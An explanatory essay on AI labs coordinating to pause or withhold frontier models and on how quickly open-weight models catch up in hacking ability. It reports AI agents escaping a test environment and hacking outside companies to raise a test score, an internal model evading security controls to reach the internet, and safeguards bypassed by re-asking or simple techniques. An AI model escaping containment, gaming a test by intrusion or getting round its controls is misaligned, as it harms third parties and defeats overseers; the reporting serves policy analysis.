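| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to release a model or wait, and higher numbers are better outcomes. If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both release and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the leading AI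 companies in the summer of 2026.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. They were mainly worried about companies that skimp on safety to reach the market first, but the conditions apply equally to holding back a model. One is trust that the others will cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs in the table. Cooperation is more likely if joint restraint is worth more (a higher 3), if a company loses less by holding back alone (a higher 1), if it gains less by releasing alone (a lower 4), and if a race that everybody joins looks worse (a lower 2).

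With the payoffs in the table, A would release even if it were certain that B would wait, so trust is not enough. But if customers disliked a company that released while its competitor waited, and this reduced the payoff from releasing alone to 2.5, A would prefer to wait if B waited and to release if B released. A should then wait only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will wait. An outside auditor, or anything else that lets A check on B, could give A that confidence. With the original payoffs, a fine of 2 for any release would make waiting the better choice whatever B did, so A would no longer need to trust B.

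Companies also have a reason to keep an agreement because they deal with one another repeatedly, and one that breaks it this year may find nobody willing to cooperate next year. That reason weakens if a company thinks one release could put it permanently ahead. Some people in the industry now think a release could do this, because they expect AI systems to start building their own successors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the payoffs are less bleak than those of a prisoner's dilemma. In his November essay, he describes a "race to the top" in which careful companies attract better staff and customers, and rivals then copy them. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits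 that staying ahead of the others also speeds up the field.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting effect but thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. If he is right, copying those standards doesn't make rivals safe, and Anthropic has meanwhile pushed those rivals to move faster. The recruiting argument is also more convincing for practices that cost little than for giving up months of sales.

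### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed scheme for joint restraint predates the events of 2026. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that developers should stop certain work whenever any of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons.
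2. When a model fails the tests, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards the weights, studies why the model failed and builds safeguards.
5. Everyone resumes only when the safeguards meet an agreed threshold.

Developers would also stop publishing related research, so that outsiders could not quickly build the same thing, and would restrict access to similar models already in use. Developers cannot restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so Alaga and Schuett wanted participants not to publish the weights of frontier models, though they thought publishing those of less capable models was often valuable.

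The scheme comes in four versions. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure keeps a developer to it. In another, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In a third, they all hire the same auditor, which tests every company's models and tells the other companies when one fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

If developers had agreed to a common restraint, Anthropic's report of how good Claude Mythos Preview was at finding software flaws would have led OpenAI and Google to stop work on similar models until suitable safeguards existed. In reality, Anthropic restricted only its own model. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but at the government's request.

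Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous an ability has to be to trigger a pause, and which models count as similar. They want a high threshold because pauses are disruptive, but one set too high would miss dangerous models. The scheme reverses the unilateralist's curse, since a single failed test can stop everyone. This helps prevent the most optimistic developer from going ahead alone, but causes more false alarms.

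It also gives developers a reason not to test their models thoroughly, since a company that does is more likely to halt its own work and everyone else's. A shared auditor would help because it could apply the same tests to every company. It might also reduce the legal risk of rivals talking to one another directly.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that leading laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. But people can agree with that statement and still disagree about which abilities are sufficiently dangerous.

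### Checking and enforcing a pause

A company that publishes a model's weights in breach of an agreement can't hide the breach, but nobody can undo the release. Other developers may not notice secret training for months, though they could still stop it if they did. An agreement to hold back training or internal use therefore needs people inside each company who can see what it is training and using internally.

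Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers, or giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. Amodei's version of the outside body is a team of embedded evaluators, who work in the company's offices with nearly the same access as employees. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised its evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they find. A company would struggle to conceal a large training run from people with that much access.

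Only a government can punish a company for a breach that evaluators report. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, sets out several rules a government could impose. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. A more lasting rule would make companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, which would give them little reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work, since their competitors could use the results.

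Another option would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A fourth would cap the risk a company creates, as estimated by outside assessors. The group considers this cap the best option in principle because it rewards a company for making a model safer, not only for making it later.

A risk ceiling relies on judgement, so a hostile government could abuse it to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing power applies to every company equally. This difference matters after the government's order against Anthropic in June 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power but prefers that the government block training or deployment until safeguards are ready, because this gives companies a reason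 to build safer technology.

Most of these rules would do little to stop people misusing a model that is already on sale. A company could meet the 70% rule by selling a powerful hacking tool to anyone who wanted it. An auditor concerned with misuse would have to check other things, including who has access to a model and how often its safeguards fail.

### Statements of support in July and September 2026

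Most of the proposals that companies and their employees made in 2026 were about the speed of AI progress and the risk of losing control of AI systems, with misuse a lesser concern. They are still a useful test of whether these competitors can keep to a shared restraint, because the same companies would have to cooperate to keep a dangerous model away from criminals.

Anthropic called in June for a global mechanism to slow or pause development. It said a pause could hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the call was genuine and believed Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead."

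In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early copy lists 1,171 names and a later one 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

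The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not themselves promise to slow down. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the reasoning behind the payoff table. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

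That month OpenAI also disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a test. In his September essay, Amodei argued that the field had to slow down because of this incident and because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and a limit on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with countries such as China. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators.

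Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of three rival developers endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the field needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but wrote that "the details need working through."

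None of the replies Berkowitz quotes set a speed, a start date or a penalty, so his description of this as the day industry leaders "vowed to limit themselves" is too strong. Altman did make one specific promise, that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic. This supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top, at least for a measure that does not require a company to delay a product.

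Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of its chips for AI, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. David Sacks, a former Trump official who advises the president on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that they only wanted regulation that suited them or were playing election politics.

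Sacks had a point, since both companies could have begun that weekend. But a company can sincerely want a joint limit and still refuse to slow down alone. In the payoff table, A would rather both companies wait than both release, but it would lose most if it waited alone.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly is an obvious target, even if the companies make it for safety reasons. Alaga and Schuett singled out antitrust law as a major obstacle to coordinated pausing.

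Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories, or at least to allow them by granting "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. He was right about steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying its own model, but his reply does not solve the problem of setting a shared limit on the rate of progress, which requires other companies to take part.

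An American waiver would also not protect the companies in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. Since then, it has created only one partial protection for standards agreed among competitors, which applies to sustainability standards.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through public statements on 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objected to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements"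 between powerful companies because he thought AI could escape human control and kill everyone.

To win, the subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. Companies don't break the law by independently reaching the same decision, and the statements of 12 September look much more like shared opinions than enforceable terms. The case could still discourage cooperation. If a chief executive risks a lawsuit by publicly praising a rival's safety plan, company lawyers will advise silence. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

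### What companies did on their own

Some companies slowed down in 2026, but separately. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. In both cases, OpenAI was responding to its own failures.

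Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the temporary slowdowns so far were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and thought the companies had not yet used the time for serious preventive controls. His call for predictable pacing fits the theory well, because a rival can't plan around a pause that nobody promised and that could end at any moment.

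Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. It had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the work was not good enough by then. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

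Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. The pause delayed some launches, but people could still use the models Anthropic had already released.

Anthropic began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

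The six-week training delay may achieve very little by itself. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is smaller than the delay because Anthropic continues its other research in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

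The 14-day wait looks more useful in the same model, provided the company applies it to every new system. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the effect on a later milestone, the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. They found that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped to gain.

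These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development. They also measure when new abilities will exist, not when criminals can use them. For misuse, the pause on general releases could matter more than the training delay, since most criminals cannot use a model that stays inside Anthropic. The benefit of the pause depends on how soon someone else offers a model that is just as useful to criminals.

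Anthropic also seems to have lost less by holding back than the payoff table would suggest. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A single morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have judged a six-week delay too short to matter. A delay long enough to lose customers would be a better test.

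### Did rivals follow?

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, does not report a matching delay by OpenAI. OpenAI had already delayed its own training in September, so it may have felt it had done its part. But the two companies had not agreed to pause at the same time or for the same reasons, and neither could rely on the other to continue its pause.

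The main American rivals signed only one document together in these months, the White House commitment of 29 September on controls and audits, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Nvidia signed it less than three weeks after Huang had opposed the calls to slow down, which makes sense because the accord does not limit anyone's speed. Amodei also signed, but told reporters it was only "a start".

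The companies have therefore agreed on ways to check one another's safety work but not on how fast to go or which models to hold back. The checks could still help them reach such an agreement later. In the version of the payoff table where a company must be two-thirds sure its rival will hold back, a trustworthy auditor could give it that confidence. The Seoul commitments of 2024 came closer to a promise to hold models back, but they let each company set its own threshold for doing so.

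A deal among American companies would also have to take China into account. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese companies. Lifland thinks making the most powerful AI safe will take many years, far longer than that lead. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate with China. The AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, because the American models they could steal or distill would be less capable.

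According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei suggests starting with the international agreement he thinks is most feasible, a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting users do so. He thinks common tests before release would be harder to agree on, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself harder still. This order is encouraging for efforts against misuse, because governments can oppose biological terrorism without giving up a commercial or military lead. But a ban on making such weapons would restrain terrorists only if every developer of a capable model, including those who publish their weights, kept terrorists from using it.

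## How long does it take others to build an equivalent model?

The time a developer gains by holding a model back has varied widely. OpenGPT-2 appeared just over six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, but more than two years passed before anyone could download a model the size of GPT-3. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and the first open-weight model matching it. In 2026 this lag was about four to seven months for hacking.

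### How a withheld ability spreads

One developer's access controls don't stop another from training its own model from scratch. Announcing a model can speed this up, because rivals then know, before spending anything, that the work will succeed. If the methods are published, rivals can save more time by skipping the experiments that failed. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. They think the leading companies' technical advances now reach other developers mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs, or independent discovery.

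Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which cost less to collect than equally good examples made from scratch. The new model mostly picks up abilities that the answers demonstrate. Outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query, so distillation is a much greater threat to a model on general sale than to one a company keeps in-house.

Anyone who obtains leaked or stolen weights can use the model without training one. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A leak usually makes the model available to everyone, but a thief has good reason to keep it private. A state that stole a withheld model could therefore be using it within days, while ordinary criminals waited months for an equivalent. A successful theft might never become public, and it would not show up in any of the measurements of open-weight lag.

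### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the leaders' advantage

Pilz and colleagues explain the falling cost of training by writing the relationship between money and performance as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing for training. The function f_h gives the number of calculations that money buys, and f_a converts those calculations into performance, p, such as how accurately the model predicts the next word. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a.

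Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022, the computing needed to train an image recognition model to a fixed standard halved about every nine months. If both rates applied to the same model, its training cost would halve every six and a half months and fall to about a thirteenth in two years. Language models may not improve at the same rate as image recognition, but Mosaic reported a similar change, with the price of matching GPT-3's performance falling tenfold between 2020 and 2022.

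Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that a given ability costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, which helps the richest developers as well. Suppose a company spends $100 million on the first model that can break into a network by itself. At the rates above, a developer with $8 million could train an equivalent two years later, and one with about $2 million could a year after that. But by then the first company could train a far better model for the same $100 million.

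The leading developers have also raised their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, about 20 times the estimate for GPT-3 three years earlier. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first in the models of a few large companies, then spread while those companies build more powerful ones.

The leaders lose this advantage when further improvement stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so anyone who reached that level later had nearly matched the leaders. Some kinds of misuse may work the same way. Once a model writes as well as a competent journalist, a better one adds little for a propagandist, and a follower that reaches this level has caught up for good. Hacking has probably not reached this point yet, since the newest models can complete attacks that their predecessors could not.

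The basic argument assumes that each developer can use only the models it trains. Pilz and colleagues later drop this assumption because developers sometimes publish their models' weights. A fraudster will probably never have $8 million to train a model but could use one with published weights, so the important date for misuse is when the first developer willing to publish can afford to build the model.

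### GPT-3 and the LLaMA leak

Other companies matched GPT-3 fairly quickly after OpenAI described it in May 2020. In spring 2021, Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea announced models of about the same size, and in August AI21 Labs began selling access to another. DeepMind had finished training an even larger model, Gopher, by the end of 2020 but didn't announce it for another year. None of these companies let the public download its largest model.

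Groups that wanted to publish their models took longer. EleutherAI's GPT-J, released in June 2021, had 6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. In May 2022 Meta offered the weights of OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, to researchers who applied. BLOOM, released that July, was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download, although it generally did worse than GPT-3 on tests in English. Other companies had replicated GPT-3 within about a year, but the public waited more than two years for open weights. The wait would have been much shorter if every company able to train such a model had been willing to publish it.

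Ben Cottier's 2022 report for the research group Rethink Priorities examined how GPT-3-like models spread. He concluded that the cost of computing had slowed other developers most, followed by a shortage of engineers who could manage such large training runs. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, cites his finding that OpenAI's release of GPT-3 probably sped up imitation by attracting attention, revealing technical insights and encouraging people to build open-source tools. This is a judgement about one case, and nobody can test what would have happened without the GPT-3 paper. It still suggests that a developer that guards a model's weights but advertises what the model can do loses some of the delay.

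Meta's first LLaMA model spread much faster. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023, and the weights leaked about a week later. Meta had reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, though it was less than a tenth of the size. Within days of the leak, a programmer had LLaMA running on a laptop.

In mid-March, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a small chatbot that followed instructions much as OpenAI's did. They had trained the smallest LLaMA further on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models, for less than $600. A university group could have got LLaMA's weights from Meta without the leak, but the leak let anyone else repeat the work.

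The leak of Meta's LLaMA model sped up public access to a model of this kind by less than five months. In July 2023 Meta voluntarily released a better one, Llama 2, for both research and commercial use.

### What British testers measured in July 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed American models from the months before. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the two were four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

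The study began with 70 tasks, such as attacking websites, finding flaws in programs and breaking encryption. AISI graded each task by how much experience a person would need. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person who knew little about security, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years and eight for someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

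GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

AISI also gave the models a longer problem, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four connected sections, and an attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

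GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight than those from the 70 tasks because it has far fewer simulated networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

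The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro 28 cents. An attacker could therefore make about 70 full runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated runs make up for some of V4-Pro's weakness if it fails at random, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

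Safeguards hardly affected the results. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when AISI asked it to work out how a program functioned, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The simulated networks also lacked the people and software that a well-defended company would use to detect intruders. The study covered only hacking, so it doesn't show how far open models lag in biology or persuasion.

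AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's finding, because a model can match the best model from February and still be well behind the best from June. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI did not claim to know whether open models would follow as quickly.

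### Kimi K3 and the limits of distillation

The two institutes soon tested a stronger open-weight model together, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites into a working attack. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reported that Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the other scores.

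| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 was therefore much better than GLM-5.2 at attacking a network but only a little better at building attacks on Chrome. It completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one run out of ten. That success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try again. If each run has an independent 10% chance of success, ten runs have a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

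Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain the uneven scores. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on answers from its public models would learn a lot about programming but very little about writing exploits. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, which revealed abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

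The scores fit the accusation but don't prove it. GLM-5.2 had an even lower score on ExploitBench, so exploits may be hard for developers with less computing power. There was also little time to distill Fable 5. Because of the June export-control order, it had been open to the public for less than four weeks in total when the institutes published their results on 23 July. If Moonshot did learn from Anthropic's models, older ones may have contributed more.

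The Decoder's explanation matters for access controls even if it is wrong about Moonshot. A filter that blocks dangerous answers also keeps them out of a rival's training data. The rival then has to acquire those abilities another way, which gives the developer a longer lead in the areas where it most wants one.

### The autumn models

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in the summer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry scored it for the research group Epoch AI on an index that combines several hacking tests. GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model, matching what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier.

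Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. On 29 September, Anthropic claimed in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that such models "have now arrived". It found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers consider open models dangerous. But twelve days earlier, CAISI had published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 could do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but they did not claim that the two were equally capable. A weaker model might succeed less often or against easier targets.

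On 8 December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's newest model was the first with open weights to equal Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. That was slightly sooner than the six to twelve months in which Anthropic, at the beginning of June, had expected many other companies to have comparable models.

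The new networks had better defences than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first, Doing Life, as imitating a small company that follows basic security guidance, with live antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. AISI again turned off the safeguards on the Anthropic model but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. Kimi did not refuse any requests.

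*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a test network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but didn't finish. Neither model took over the third and hardest network, Zero Energy. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

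Ten attempts are too few to compare the models precisely. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds twice, from about 3% to 56%. The tie on Zero Energy is also weak evidence, because two models of quite different ability could both fail there. The results justify calling the models comparable but not ranking Kimi first. They also don't prove that either model could take over a well-defended company, because nobody was watching these networks for intruders.

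Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the weights, to make the model less dangerous. The model AISI tested could still hack as well as Mythos 5. This may be partly because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to keep.

AISI concluded that the lag between closed and open-weight models had stayed at roughly four to seven months. The models anyone can download had nevertheless become much more capable since July, because the closed models they were catching up with had improved so much. Closed models had also continued to improve, and Martin reports that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had already beaten Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's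 best closed models in 2027.

### Why the estimates differ

The lag depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI measured general ability with an index that combines many tests, and found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag in general ability grew slightly, while AISI saw the lag in hacking shrink. Both findings can be right, since a developer may concentrate on different skills from one year to the next. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an earlier estimate of four to eight months, but it relied on outside data about general performance and doesn't show whether the lag in hacking was growing or shrinking.

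A statistical choice accounts for another two months. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. AISI compares the release dates of two matching models, while Epoch's general study measures how old the matched closed model is on each day of the period, so its lag grows whenever open developers publish nothing new. On 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) said that the best open-weight model was about as good at hacking as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That model, GLM-5.3, had been out since at least 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues,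 2026) discussed it. If Mantell and Stewart were counting back from October, the lag at GLM-5.3's release was at least two months shorter.

Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged Mythos 5 by about four and a half months, counting to Moonshot's launch of the model, or by between five and six months, counting to the release of its weights. The launch date is better for measuring when criminals could first try the model, but the later date is better for measuring how long access could be controlled, because until then Moonshot could have closed accounts or withdrawn the model. The start date is just as debatable. If Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, the defenders' head start began on 7 April and lasted at least seven months before weights of that quality were public.

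All these studies compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that leading companies don't always release their best models, so the true lag may be longer. The pause that Anthropic announced in November will make this problem worse. If developers of closed models stop releasing better ones while open models improve, the measured gap will shrink even if open models are falling further behind the unreleased ones. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests.

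Comparing models across several years is even harder. Cloutier and colleagues argue that one fixed set of tests can't do it, because each test suits only the models of its era. Models from 2023 score close to zero on 2026 tests, and the best open and closed models may both score nearly full marks on older tests, so a large difference in ability can look small in either case.

An open model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable than the best closed model. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, with a score of 51 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Fable 5, scored 60.

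### Waiting for the first of several developers

The lag depends partly on how many developers would publish an equivalent model. In a simple calculation with invented numbers, suppose n developers work independently, and each takes a random time, averaging 24 months, before it publishes. Suppose also that the times follow an exponential distribution, which means that a developer that hasn't yet published is as likely to do so next month as it was in the first month. The chance that none of them has published after t months is:

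e^(−nt/24)

With n developers, the first publication then comes after 24/n months on average, which is 24 months for one developer, 12 for two and three for eight. The chance that somebody has published within six months is 22% with one developer and 86% with eight.

Under this formula, a partial agreement adds little delay. If one of eight developers promises never to publish, the average wait rises from three months to 24/7, or about 3.4, which adds less than two weeks. The same promise from one of two developers doubles the wait from 12 months to 24. Most of the benefit therefore comes from persuading the last few developers, who are probably the least interested in an agreement.

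The exponential distribution is unrealistic at the start, because it gives some chance that a developer will publish an equivalent the day after the announcement. Suppose instead that each developer needs at least four months to train and test a model, and then takes another 20 on average. Each still averages 24 months, but the first of eight now publishes after an average of 4 + 20/8, or 6.5 months. The fixed minimum protects the original developer however many rivals it has. Distillation and published methods shorten the minimum, and a leak of the weights removes it.

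Real developers aren't independent either. A useful paper can speed them all up at once, and a chip shortage can slow them all down. They also differ in wealth, skill and willingness to publish, so the fastest developer's speed matters more than the average. Huawei, Naver and DeepMind built models at GPT-3's scale but didn't publish the largest ones, so they wouldn't count towards n. The value of n can also change, as it did when Meta began publishing its models openly in 2023.

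With these invented numbers, AISI's measured lag of four to seven months would fit four, five or six independent developers. It would fit a single company that reliably needs half a year equally well, so the lag alone can't show how many developers an agreement would have to include. In 2026, two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot, published the open-weight models that set the record for hacking. An agreement that left out either company could have lengthened the wait only until that company released its next model.

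## Has the delay reduced harm?

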